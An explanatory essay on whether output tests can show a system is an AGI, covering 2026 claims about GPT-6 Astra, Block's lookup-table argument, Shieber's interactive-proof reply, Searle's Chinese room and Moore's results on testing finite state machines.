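# Can Output Tests Show Whether a System Is an Artificial General Intelligence?

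## What is meant by AGI, and what is an output test?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can do a very wide range of intellectual tasks, including unfamiliar ones, about as well as a person can. For most of its history, people used the term for something in the future. In September 2026, the president of OpenAI and the chief executive of Nvidia both spoke of AGI as something that already exists.

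OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters that Astra might turn out to mark the arrival of AGI, and he ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Days later Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes the chips OpenAI trained Astra on, declared that AGI had arrived (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). He had already declared this once earlier in the year (TechSpot, *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*).

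Brockman's version was much softer. According to Fried, Brockman personally believes that OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves users to decide whether Astra qualifies. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a news report in which Brockman concedes that AGI is a "gray, fuzzy thing" and, when asked whether this was a formal declaration, calls it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, Brockman would not commit to which model would cross "most people's AGI threshold", saying it might be the previous one, Astra or the next.

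The AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), a week after the launch, that neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition, a test or a threshold. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...", a line Franzen (2026) quoted in discussing the launch in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, but neither man tied his claim to it. Brockman's colleagues gave other answers at about the same time, which Huxiu collected in *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) (roughly, "GPT-6 is already this strong, so why won't we call it AGI?"). Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that OpenAI was not quite there but would have an internal system worth calling AGI by the end of 2026, and Mark Chen, the chief research officer, put the company 80% of the way there. The three executives gave these three answers within ten days, and they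 would probably not have differed this much over whether a model had passed a particular exam.

The critics also had different objections. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objected that AGI has no stable definition, so a test score can't be evidence of it. More testing could settle Walsh's claim but would not answer Johnson's objection. Astra had just done very well on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning in unfamiliar games, but the foundation that runs the test said it was not claiming Astra was AGI.

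### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" identified such systems by what they could do. Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used it in his 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*, where he discussed AGI alongside machines that would build things molecule by molecule. Gubrud argued that either technology could automate military production so completely that two roughly equal powers would each feel pressed to start a build-up before the other did. His argument required that AGI systems could replace human brains in jobs from running a mine or a factory to flying an aeroplane or planning a battle, but it didn't depend on how they worked inside.

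Hardly anyone noticed Gubrud's use of the term, and a group of AI researchers invented it again about five years later. *Who coined the term “AGI”?* gives Ben Goertzel's first-hand account. Around 2002, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book, provisionally titled "Real AI", on approaches to broad, human-level AI. Goertzel thought the title too controversial and emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, a former employee, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel "didn't love it tremendously" but liked the other options less. The phrase spread after the book came out, which was in 2005 by Goertzel's account and in 2007 by IBM's. When Gubrud said in an online discussion that the term was already taken, Legg recalled, according to Huxiu, that the reaction was more or less to ask who he was.

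The term "strong AI" was already in use, but its natural opposite is "weak AI", which Goertzel thought was an insulting label for something like Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion. Philosophers also used "strong AI" for a claim about whether machines have minds. "General intelligence" instead recalled the *g* factor, the general ability that psychologists take IQ tests to measure. Goertzel acknowledged that the new name was imperfect too, because no real system will ever be totally general and nobody quite knows what "intelligence" means. Legg and a co-author once collected more than seventy definitions of it.

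Companies adopted the term anyway. According to an article on the site of SPE, the petroleum engineers' society, Demis Hassabis, who founded the AI company DeepMind with Legg, hesitated on stage in August 2010 before saying that his talk would be about ways of building "AGI". OpenAI later wrote the term into its charter. By the autumn of 2026, Information Age reported, OpenAI's head, Altman, was calling it an "irrelevant marketing term", even though the company's president had just welcomed everyone to the AGI era.

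### Generality and level of ability

Some of the disagreement about AGI arises because the word is used both for how wide a range of tasks a system can handle and for how well it handles them. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, separates the two by comparing a pocket calculator with the first large language models, which were programs trained to predict the next word of a text. A calculator multiplies eight-digit numbers faster and more reliably than any human being, but it can do almost nothing else. The early language models would attempt a poem, a recipe, a translation or a sum, and do most of them badly.

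Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google says that AGI arrived when machines began to have language. The "G" requires only generality, and the language models of 2023 could already do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Predicting the next word of an arbitrary text takes a good deal of knowledge about the world as well as grammar, so on this view a system that masters that one task also learns to do an open-ended range of others.

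Musser raises the objection that language is a separate faculty in people. Someone who has lost the use of words through brain damage may still play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no clean separation between their linguistic and reasoning abilities. That may well be right, but it means that an argument for generality that began with what the models can do depends heavily on a claim about what goes on inside them. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, looks at how the models learned and reaches the opposite conclusion. He says a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the whole Internet first.

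Meanwhile, many people have raised the level of skill they require for AGI. Agüera y Arcas observes that "AGI" now often means what researchers would once have called superintelligence, a machine well above any human. Goertzel regards the human level as "an arbitrary point" on the way to superintelligence. Two people may therefore agree about everything Astra can and can't do but disagree about whether AGI exists. Someone who requires only breadth can say it arrived several years ago, while someone who also requires superhuman skill can say it hasn't arrived.

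A single test score makes this worse because it mixes breadth with level. Suppose a test has ten equally weighted tasks. A system that gets 70% on every task scores 70% overall, and so does one that gets 100% on seven tasks and 0% on the other three. Current models look more like the second system than people do. They do very well on some tasks and badly on others that people find no harder, which researchers call a jagged profile. Walsh's bet about the eight-year-old is a bet on this unevenness.

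### What an output test scores

General intelligence is a construct, a property that people infer from measurements because they cannot observe it directly. IQ is a familiar example. Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for how well a test measures the construct it claims to measure. Johnson's objection to the Astra claims is fundamentally about construct validity.

An operational definition fixes a term by the procedure for measuring it, so that "intelligent" means "passes this test". Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950 is the classic example, at least as Brockman described it to Stratechery. In Brockman's account, Turing saw that "intelligent" had no good definition and proposed to call a machine intelligent if a person talking to it could not tell it from another human. Under such a definition, any machine that passes is intelligent, but people who think a machine could pass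 and still lack something are treating intelligence as a construct, for which the test is only evidence. This causes trouble because a person can announce a result in the operational sense and let the audience understand it in the other.

Turing's game is an output test, meaning one that scores only what a system produces in response to inputs. Outputs can be answers or actions, such as moves in a game or clicks on a web page. They also include the step-by-step reasoning that many current models write before they answer, since it is more text from the same model. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) describes this reasoning as at best a partial and unreliable record of the computation that led to the answer. The computation by which a system gets from input to output is its internal process.

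Most proposed tests for AGI are output tests. The AGI Society compared Astra's results with a long list of them, including Turing's game, a coffee test, a robot student test and an employment test, and concluded that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted. The Lovelace Test, also on the list, is only partly an output test. To pass it, a system must originate something that its designers cannot explain by its design, so a judge has to know something about the design as well as the output.

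In an interview with Stratechery, Brockman gave a reason to judge a system by its outputs. The interviewer had suggested that AGI might need a model that keeps learning. Today's systems mostly remember by writing notes to themselves and reading them back, while the underlying network stays the same. Brockman answered that whether memory is in notes or in the network is one of the "details", and that what matters is whether the system behaves as you would expect of something that can learn and adapt to you. If both kinds of memory led to the same behaviour in every situation, it would be hard to say what the system with notes lacked. But they may not, and a fairly short test could easily fail to reveal the difference.

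### The same outputs by different steps

The usual vocabulary for this comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, who held that we can describe any information-processing system at three levels: computational (what it computes), algorithmic (the procedure it uses), and implementational (the physical medium in which the procedure runs).

Two programs can compute the same thing by different procedures, as insertion sort and merge sort do. Insertion sort takes the numbers one at a time and puts each in its place among those already sorted, the way many people arrange a hand of cards. Merge sort repeatedly splits the list in half until only single numbers remain, then merges them back together in order. Given 5, 2, 4, 1, both return 1, 2, 4, 5, and they agree on every other list of numbers too. A person could also follow the insertion-sort steps by hand with numbered cards, which would change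 the medium but not the procedure. The sorted lists can't show which program produced them, but timing the programs probably would, because on a shuffled list of a thousand numbers insertion sort makes about 250,000 comparisons and merge sort fewer than 9,000.

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called two systems weakly equivalent when they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent when they also use the same algorithm, built from the same basic operations. The two sorting programs are weakly but not strongly equivalent. Richardson and colleagues note that Turing's game tests only for weak equivalence between a machine and a person.

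Richardson and colleagues discuss a recent language model called Centaur, which another group built by further training an existing model on more than ten million choices that people had made in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts what people will do, even on tasks outside its training, better than models that researchers designed for those tasks. Yet it often still matches people's choices when experimenters delete the instructions or make them misleading, so it is very unlikely to be using the instructions as people do. Richardson and colleagues class it as weakly equivalent to human cognition at most. "At most" is right because weak equivalence requires a match on every input, and Centaur fails to match people on some. The experimenters found this difference by changing the inputs, without examining the model's internal workings.

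Strong equivalence in Pylyshyn's sense would be a strange requirement for an AGI. A language model and a brain almost certainly don't run the same algorithm, and Richardson and colleagues see no reason why they should. They rename Pylyshyn's standard "hard" equivalence and use "strong" for a looser match on seven features of how a solver works, such as trying and revising, or returning to the same material over time. Other critics of output tests can ask for less than that. They want to know whether the machine's process carries over to unfamiliar tasks or is a large stock of narrow competence that happens to cover the tasks in the test, and they need not care whether the machine thinks like a person.

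People who argue about AGI often confuse what a system can do, how it does it, and whether it is conscious. For example, one of the jobs in Fried's report on the launch is drafting a tax return from a wage statement. Whether Astra gets the figures right is a question about what it can do, and an output test is a good way to answer it. Whether Astra worked from the rules or from the many finished returns it may have seen in training is a question about how it does the job. Whether it experiences anything while doing the job is a question about consciousness, which is not at issue here because every definition of AGI quoted above could be true of a machine that experiences nothing. The first two questions are much harder to separate, because a tester sees only some of the tasks, and what the system will do with next year's tax rules depends on how it handled this year's.

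## Does a lookup table that answers like a person show that outputs are not enough?

A lookup table is a stored list that pairs each possible input with a ready-made output. A program with a table of every possible wage statement and its finished tax return could fill in anyone's return by copying the right entry, without doing any arithmetic. For decades, philosophers have discussed a version that holds conversations. A large enough table could answer every remark as a person would, but hardly anyone wants to call it intelligent. If it isn't, a system can produce all the outputs of an intelligent being without being intelligent.

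The lookup-table objection to Turing's test goes back at least to 1956. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, credits it to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research. They noted that someone could in principle build a machine with "a complete set of arbitrarily chosen responses" to all possible inputs. The machine would pass the test, but it would not fit what people ordinarily mean by thinking. Shannon and McCarthy gave the point only a few lines, and the philosopher Ned Block built a full argument on it 25 years later.

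### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block first looked for the best definition of intelligence his opponents could use. The crudest candidate is the operational one, which makes the Turing test infallible by definition, so nobody could even ask whether a machine had failed for an irrelevant reason. Defining intelligence as a disposition to pass the test is a little better, but it still relies on human judges, who may reject an intelligent machine because its style is odd or accept a mindless one.

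People can respond to a simple program as if it were a person. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about 200 lines that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out keywords. If you typed that your father was afraid of everybody, it might ask what else came to mind when you thought of your father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

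So Block removed the judges from the definition. He assumed, for the sake of argument, that someone could define a "sensible" reply without mentioning intelligence, though he doubted it. He also replaced the disposition with a capacity, because a paralysed person, or a clever one who plays dumb, can be intelligent without showing it. He then defined intelligence as the capacity to produce "a sensible sequence of verbal responses" to whatever anyone might say, so the definition doesn't depend on a judge thinking of good questions.

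He then described a machine that meets the definition. A typist can type only so many sentences in an hour, and English has a finite number of words, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is enormous but finite. Imagine that a large and clever team lists every such conversation in which the second party's replies are sensible, and stores the list in the machine. To keep the replies consistent, the team might choose what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C and types the fourth sentence of one of them, and so on until the hour is up. In a tidier version, the team stores a branching tree with a single reply to each thing the judge could say at each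 point.

This machine can respond sensibly to whatever the judge types, but according to Block it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, a programmer thought of that pun beforehand for exactly that conversation. Block concludes that the capacity to respond sensibly is not sufficient for intelligence, and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the information processing behind it. He calls this doctrine psychologism. In Pylyshyn's terms, Aunt Bertha and a perfect table of her responses would be weakly equivalent for an hour, but Block claims that only Aunt Bertha would be thinking.

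Psychologism allows that machines could be intelligent without thinking the way people do. Block imagines Martians who publish in our journals and make films we enjoy, but whose minds run on different engineering principles. He says it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent. He claims only that at least one kind of processing, the table's, can't amount to intelligence, because it lacks a certain "richness". He admits that he can't say much about what this richness is, but he doesn't think he has to, since you can reject a definition of life that implies paper clips are alive without having a better one.

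### Is the table really unintelligent?

The argument depends on the reader agreeing that the table is no more intelligent than a toaster. Block supports this intuition with a chess player called Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves onto the other's board. Jones plays brilliant chess, but nobody who knew his method would admire him for it. But Block says the table would be just as unintelligent without any borrowing, if it had come together by cosmic accident with no programmers, because all it does is look for a match.

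Some critics argue that the machine's replies would be flawed. The team recorded them in advance, so the machine can't discuss this morning's news, and it has nothing left to say after an hour. Block answers that a castaway couldn't discuss the news either, that the team could prepare for a test of any given length, and that people also stop talking when they die. In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), Hanoch Ben-Yami argued against Block that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not the nature of its processes, reveals that it lacks intelligence. If he is right, the machine is not an example of intelligent behaviour without intelligence.

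McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, disputes the intuition. He thinks people picture a clerk looking things up, notice that the clerk understands nothing, and forget to ask about the table. Suppose researchers had a program that modelled Aunt Bertha's mind, leaving aside whether it had experiences. Software engineers routinely use tools that rewrite a program into a longer, faster one that does the same thing, for example by replacing a loop that runs three times with three copies of its contents. Because the conversation ends after an hour, the model can take only a finite number of paths, and McDermott argues that enough of these rewritings would turn it into Block's table. Each rewriting preserves the program's behaviour, and no single one seems to remove its intelligence.

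This is a real problem for anyone who relies on the toaster remark alone. I don't think it's decisive, though.

A series of small changes with no obvious boundary can still end in something quite different, as losing hairs one at a time ends in baldness. The rewriting would also require working out in advance what Aunt Bertha would say to every possible remark. If any thinking happens, most of it seems to happen before the table is finished, and Block could treat this table much as he treats the one the programmers wrote.

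### How big the table would be

In the tree version, the number of entries depends only on what the judge can say, because the judge's words determine the machine's replies. If the judge had just ten remarks to choose from at each turn, the table would need 10 entries for the first turn, 100 for the second and 1,000 for the third. Each extra turn needs ten times as many entries as the one before, so the table grows exponentially.

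Now suppose the judge types 1,000 characters of English, or about 200 words. With 26 letters and a space, there are 27^1000 possible strings, or about 10^1431, but almost all of them are gibberish. Shannon estimated in 1951 that English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, as much as a coin toss. That leaves roughly 2^1000, or 10^301, strings that a judge is at all likely to type. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms, so even if each atom could hold one entry, the table would need the atoms of 10^221 universes.

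Other estimates of the table's size differ widely because they count different things. Block started from an estimate of 10^30 grammatical twenty-word sentences, guessed that 10^15 of them make sense, and allowed a hundred sentences in an hour-long conversation, which gives 10^1500 possible conversations. McDermott let the judge type up to 500 characters at a time, including some made-up words and punctuation, and found about 10^367 possible inputs for a single turn. Over fifty turns, that gives a tree with more than 10^17,000 branching points. Every version of the table would be far too large to fit in the universe.

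### Whether the size matters

Block anticipated the objection that no such table could exist, so any real machine that passes must be doing something better. He was attacking a definition of intelligence, and a definition is supposed to hold in every conceivable case, so the table only has to be logically possible. He added that physics might even allow it, since matter somewhere could be infinitely divisible and the whole tape might then fit inside a human head. Shieber says that current physics rules this out, because a region of space can hold only a limited amount of information, however finely its matter divides.

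The philosopher Daniel Dennett raised the objection about size with Block at a conference in 1978. He proposed redefining intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly by some method that avoids the exponential explosion. Block replied that anyone who accepts this definition has conceded his point, since it is partly about how the machine works. He also thought the word "avoids" was unclear. If it only means postponing the explosion for long enough, a cleverly trimmed table might still qualify. If it means never facing an explosion, people might not qualify, because for all we know our brains only postpone it too.

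This is a fair answer about definitions, but a test can also detect something hidden. Dennett, in *Turing's Brainchild*, describes Turing's proposal as scientific rather than behaviourist. On his reading, whatever thinking is, we should be able to observe it "unmistakably if indirectly" through its effects. He compares the test to the net on a basketball hoop, which shows whether the ball went through even though scoring does not consist in moving the net. On this view, one can agree with Block that the internal process matters and still trust the test to detect it.

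Shieber tries to work out how far we can trust an output test, using an idea from computer science called an interactive proof. In an interactive proof, a checker asks a prover unpredictable questions that the prover can answer reliably only if the claim is true. Suppose a prover claims that two large networks of points and lines have different structures, and you can't check this yourself. You secretly pick one network at random, scramble its labels and ask which one it was. A powerful enough prover can always tell if the structures differ, but can only guess if they are the same, because the scrambled copy could then have come from either network. A prover making a false claim therefore passes one round half the time, and passes twenty rounds in a row less than once in a million attempts.

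Shieber offers this as an analogy for the Turing test, not as a formal equivalent. Suppose a machine has a general capacity for conversation if it would respond sensibly to more than half of all possible sequences of remarks. If the judge tries *k* sequences chosen at random, the probability that a machine without this capacity responds sensibly to more than 75% of them is less than e^(−*k*/16). For 100 sequences that is about 1 in 500, and for 1,000 it is about 1 in 10^27. A pass is therefore evidence about how the machine would respond to all the questions the judge didn't ask. This is a problem for the lookup table because it would need replies to those questions too, and replies to the ones the judge did ask would take up very little room.

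Shieber calculates how long a test has to be before the table can't fit in the universe. He starts with a deliberately generous estimate of how much the universe could store, one bit in every cube about 10^-35 metres across. That comes to 10^184 bits, which he rounds up to 10^200, or a little under 2^670. At one bit per character, a judge needs about 670 characters, or 140 words, before the likely inputs outnumber the bits in the universe, and saying that much takes less than a minute. With better physical estimates, of 10^120 or 10^90 bits, the test can be shorter still. Even if the universe could hold 10^1200 bits, 800 words would be enough.

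So a few minutes of open questioning can rule out Block's machine if the machine has to physically exist. But the calculation assumes that the judge picks from all possible remarks, which is not true of most AI tests. A fixed exam with 1,000 questions needs a table with only 1,000 entries, which would fit on any phone. Shieber describes a related problem, the "cooked demo", in which the questioner keeps to subjects that the machine handles well, so the transcript impresses outsiders but proves nothing. The size of the table protects a test only if the machine's makers couldn't foresee the questions, and even then a finite test can prove only a limited amount about an unknown system.

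Ruling out a lookup table also doesn't show that a system is intelligent. Shieber says he has answered only one argument against the Turing test. He gives a six-line program that takes two Turing tests at once by passing each judge's messages to the other. Each judge is then talking to an obviously intelligent being, though the program stores almost nothing. Block described other machines that might avoid the combinatorial explosion, such as one that simulates all the neurons in your brain to work out what you would type. He suggested that this machine, too, is arguably unintelligent. Far fewer people share that intuition than share the one about the table, and Block told Shieber in 2002 that this kind of claim went too far.

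### Efficiency as a clue

Computer scientists usually describe the difference between a lookup table and a practical program by how the resources each needs grow as the task gets longer. The table's size grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. An efficient program's needs grow only polynomially, for example with the square of the length, so a conversation twice as long takes four times the resources.

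Scott Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), used the table for nearly the opposite purpose to Block's. He was arguing against the physicist Roger Penrose, who held that human mathematicians can do something no computer can. Any conversation that would convince you that someone is conscious is finite (Aaronson generously allows 10^20 bits), so a finite table for it exists as a mathematical object. So no theorem about what computers can and can't compute will show that they must fail the Turing test. A sceptic would have to claim instead that any program that passes must be hopelessly inefficient, like the table. Aaronson knew of no compelling evidence for that claim in 2011, and it looks weaker now that language models hold long conversations on ordinary data-centre hardware.

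Aaronson also discusses the argument that efficiency is a sign of a mind. If a compact program could pass the test, the natural explanation would be that it contains representations of abstract concepts and has some ability to learn and reason. He finds this "extremely interesting" but notes an odd consequence. If two programs behaved identically but one was polynomial and the other exponential, that difference alone would mean that only the first had a mind. He declines to say whether that could be true.

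Much of the oddness goes away if efficiency is only evidence of intelligence. A small program that does well on a wide range of inputs probably has some useful internal structure, and it may be intelligent because of that structure rather than because it is small.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin agrees that the table wouldn't fit in the visible universe but calls this "beside the point", because the example was conceptual from the start. He made this argument in a February 2026 comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a blog post about a *Nature* commentary arguing that current AI systems are already generally intelligent. In his view, once we know that an unintelligent system could produce the right behaviour, it is an open question how big such a system has to be. He added that language models prove that an unintelligent system with generally good outputs "need not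 be bigger than the visible universe".

Maudlin's first point is correct, and Block made it himself. A conceivable counterexample refutes a definition no matter how much storage it would need. But Maudlin's remark about language models assumes that they are unintelligent, which the *Nature* commentators deny. He has separate reasons for thinking so, based on what else we know about people and computers, and his claim has to rest on those. The table is a reason to think that unintelligent systems with good outputs are conceivable, but not a reason to expect a small one.

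### Is a language model a compressed table?

You could, in principle, turn any program that runs for a limited time into a table by writing down its output for every input. In that sense every such program, including a language model, is a compressed table. The same is true of a pocket calculator, so the description is not very informative unless we also know how much the program compresses the table and how.

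A model with a trillion parameters, or adjustable numbers, at 16 bits each takes up 1.6 × 10^13 bits, which is about 2^44. By Shieber's reasoning, that is too small to hold a separate reply to every likely input longer than about 44 characters, or nine words, even if each reply took up only one bit. For longer inputs, the model has to use the same stored material to answer many different ones.

McDermott gives an example of how this can work. Suppose the judge says that his name is Pradeep and that he will ask about it later. A pure table needs a separate enormous branch for Pradeep, Fred, Michio and every other name the judge could have given. If the machine has a slot for storing the name, all these branches collapse into one. The slot is trivial, but a machine that has it is no longer just matching strings, because it keeps track of something in the conversation. McDermott thinks that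 a handful of such devices could not reduce 10^17,000 branching points to a practical number, and that doing so would take serious research into how to represent knowledge, grammar and the topic of a conversation.

However, compression alone doesn't show which regularities a machine has found. A table of the products of all pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 9,999 has 100 million entries, and a few lines of code for long multiplication can reproduce all of it. Any program that short which gets every entry right must contain a correct method of multiplying. But if the examiner checks only the last digit and the rough size of each answer, an equally short program could pass by multiplying the last digits and estimating the rest, without ever doing a full multiplication.

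Weizenbaum's psychiatrist program was much smaller than any language model, yet it had a reply to every input. It exploited the regularity that people will often keep talking if you turn their own sentences back into questions. According to McDermott, Dowe and Hajek proposed in the late 1990s that a machine taking the Turing test should also have to be reasonably small, so that it would have to compress some information about the world. The psychiatrist would easily have met a size limit, but it couldn't keep giving good answers over a wide range of subjects, and people who set out to probe it rarely stayed fooled for long. Small size is impressive only when the system also answers varied and hard-to-predict questions accurately.

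Language models do far better than that program on both counts, so they must exploit much deeper regularities. But they could still answer different questions in different ways. Block imagined a hybrid machine that would use a fairly small number of stored conversations, plus tricks for everything else, and would do only as well as most people. McDermott thought this was hopeless, and with hand-written tricks it probably was. A trained model, though, might store some very common answers nearly word for word, handle other questions with a rough rule of thumb, and use a general method for the rest. Neither its total size nor a good score on questions of unknown type would reveal the proportions.

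### Searle's Chinese room

People often confuse Block's argument with one that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese symbols. Chinese speakers pass written questions in through a slot. The person follows the rules and sends back answers that the Chinese speakers find perfectly good, without understanding a word of the questions or the answers. According to Searle, a computer that follows the same rules by running a program has nothing that the person lacks, so running a program can't be enough for understanding.

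Both arguments describe a machine that gives good answers with seemingly no thought behind them, but Searle's claim is much broader. Block objects to one extremely simple kind of processing. His objection wouldn't apply to a program that learned, reasoned and solved problems, and he thinks some symbol-manipulating systems are intelligent. Searle's objection would apply to any program, however sophisticated. Shieber treats Block's argument as the stronger one because he considers Searle's premise "too woolly to argue against".

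Aaronson recounts that Searle's critics complained the story works only because readers imagine a simplistic rulebook, like a giant lookup table. A rulebook that could sustain a conversation in Chinese and still fit in a room would have to be extraordinarily sophisticated. That may weaken the intuition, but Searle could reply that a sophisticated rulebook is still a set of rules.

The difference between Block's and Searle's arguments affects what evidence could settle a dispute about AGI. If researchers examined a model's internals and found general methods of reasoning instead of stored answers, they would have an answer to a critic who follows Block. The same finding wouldn't answer a critic who follows Searle, because that critic already assumes that the program could be arbitrarily clever. Searle's question is about understanding, which most definitions of AGI don't mention.

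### Which claims about AGI the table refutes

If the table is unintelligent, Block has proved that intelligence is not the same as a capacity for the right outputs, so no definition that mentions only outputs can capture the ordinary concept. He has not proved that anyone could build a machine that gives the right outputs without being intelligent, and he does not say what kind of processing would be rich enough to count as intelligent.

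A company can avoid the proof by defining AGI without the ordinary concept of intelligence. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines it in terms of economically valuable work. Someone who sincerely adopts that definition can say that a table that did all the work would be an AGI, whether or not it thinks. Against the charge that he is merely redefining a word, Block points out that people already treat performance as misleading when it only reflects someone else's intelligence. But that defence rests on how people use the word "intelligent", so it doesn't apply to a term that a company has defined for itself.

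The complete table would also be perfectly reliable within the limits of its entries, because it would have a stored answer for every possible input. Incomplete machines would do well on the inputs that their stored answers and rules of thumb cover and badly on the rest. Unlike Block's machine, they differ from a generally intelligent system in their outputs as well as in their workings, so a tester could detect the difference by asking the right questions.

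## What can a finite number of outputs prove about an unknown system?

In 1956 Edward Moore, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, proved that when you know nothing about a machine, no finite list of questions is guaranteed to include the right ones. His paper, *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* ("gedanken-experiments" are thought experiments), appeared in the same book as Shannon and McCarthy's remark about lookup tables.

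Moore's proof is about state machines. A state machine is always in one of a fixed number of states, and its current state and latest input determine its output and next state. An experimenter can choose the machine's inputs and observe its outputs but can't look inside it. Moore showed that for any finite experiment on one machine, some other machine would give all the same results but behave differently on an input the experimenter didn't try.

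### Two machines that agree for three presses

Imagine two sealed boxes, each with buttons A and B and a light that flashes green or red after every press. The first box has only one state and always flashes green. The second is a kind of combination lock with four states. It starts in state 1 and follows these rules:

| Current state | Press A | Press B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | green, go to 2 | green, stay in 1 |
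| 2 | green, go to 1 | green, go to 3 |
| 3 | green, go to 1 | green, go to 4 |
| 4 | red, go to 1 | green, go to 1 |

Only state 4 can produce a red flash, and reaching it takes at least three presses. So the two boxes agree on all 14 sequences of one, two or three presses. Of the 16 possible sequences of four presses, they differ on one, A-B-B-A.

A tester who tries all 16 will find the difference. But a lock with a five-press code, using five states, would pass all 16 tests. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (Vaandrager and Melse, 2024) explains the general case: if the longest test has *N* inputs, a machine can behave correctly for the first *N* inputs and differently from then on. Real programs can do this by accident, for example when a counter overflows, or runs past the largest number it can store (Peleska, 2008).

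Moore's other example, a combination lock, shows that even a very simple machine can hide something from a tester. Block's table has to be enormous because it must match a person on every input. A lock with a six-digit code needs only six states, but a tester who doesn't know the code may have to try a million combinations.

### What changes if you know the machine's size

Moore's result assumes that the unknown machine could be any size. Suppose instead that the tester knows the box has at most four states. The shortest route to a state never passes through the same state twice, so it takes at most three presses, and a fourth press shows what the box does in that state. If the tester restarts the box before each of the 16 four-press sequences and sees only green, then no reachable state produces red, and the box will show only green for any sequence of presses, however long.

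Engineers call this kind of work conformance testing. They want to find out whether an unknown machine behaves in the same way as a specification, which is a known machine that behaves correctly. M. P. Vasilevskii in 1973 and Tsun Chow in 1978 independently found a general method for this, now called the W-method. For each state of the specification, the tester enters a sequence that should bring the machine to that state. The tester then enters a few arbitrary inputs, to expose any extra states that the specification doesn't have, and finally a sequence that gives different outputs in different states, to check that the machine is in the right one. Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026) state the guarantee precisely in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*: if the machine has no more than the assumed number of states and passes every test, it gives the right outputs on all of the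 infinitely many possible inputs.

In *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines* (1978), Chow applied the method by hand to parts of three real designs. A graphics command language with 7 states and 18 inputs needed about 400 test sequences, which exposed eight errors. A process control module with 5 states and 4 inputs needed 48, which exposed a subtle error that two more common ways of choosing tests could have missed. These numbers are manageable partly because Chow assumed in each case that the correct version had no more states than the design he was checking. He acknowledged that this limit has to come from human judgment.

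The number of tests grows very quickly as the limit rises. According to *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022), the W-method needs on the order of *n*² × *p*^(*e*+1) tests, where *n* is the number of states in the specification, *p* is the number of possible inputs and *e* is the number of extra states the unknown machine might have. With ten states and ten inputs, that is about 1,000 tests if there are no extra states and 10,000 if there may be one. If there may be ten, it is about 10 trillion, which would take more than 300 years at a thousand tests a second.

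Ten extra states is not many. Vaandrager and Melse point out that each additional yes-or-no variable in a program can double the number of states, and that a tester usually has no sensible way to limit it to a small number. Every real computer's finite memory limits its number of states, but Peleska notes that this limit is far too large to be useful in practice.

A language model would be a particularly bad case. If its parameters are fixed and it has no outside memory, its state is essentially the text so far. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces and room for a million of them, it could have as many as 10^5,000,000 states. Most models also choose their words partly at random, so the same input can lead to different outputs. Kocsis and colleagues have extended the W-method to some machines that can respond to an input in more than one way, but this doesn't reduce the number of states.

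Vaandrager and Melse suggest an assumption that may be more realistic than a limit on the number of states. The tester assumes that any state of the machine is only a few inputs away from a situation the tests already cover. They prove that the W-method's tests are complete under this assumption too, even though it allows for exponentially more states. The assumption still rules out a lock with a long code. It may be reasonable to expect faults in ordinary software to lie close to familiar situations, but people who doubt AGI claims often worry about situations far from anything in the tests.

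Conformance testing also needs a specification. A telephone exchange has one, but nobody has written down what a generally intelligent system should output for every input. Even with unlimited time, a tester would have nothing to compare the candidate's outputs with.

### What complete testing would leave open

Even a proof that a model gives the same outputs as some generally intelligent being on every possible input would establish only that the two are weakly equivalent. Further output tests could not establish anything stronger.

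One detail of the theory may seem to contradict this. A state machine is minimal if no two of its states behave alike. Chow's proof uses the fact that two minimal machines with the same behaviour must have the same structure, apart from the names of their states. So if you know a machine's behaviour completely, you can work out the structure of the minimal machine with that behaviour.

But the minimal machine is only the most compact description of the behaviour, and the machine in the box may be different. The box that always flashes green might cycle through a hundred states, even though its minimal machine has only one. Insertion sort and merge sort, when limited to lists of some fixed length, share a minimal machine although they sort in different ways.

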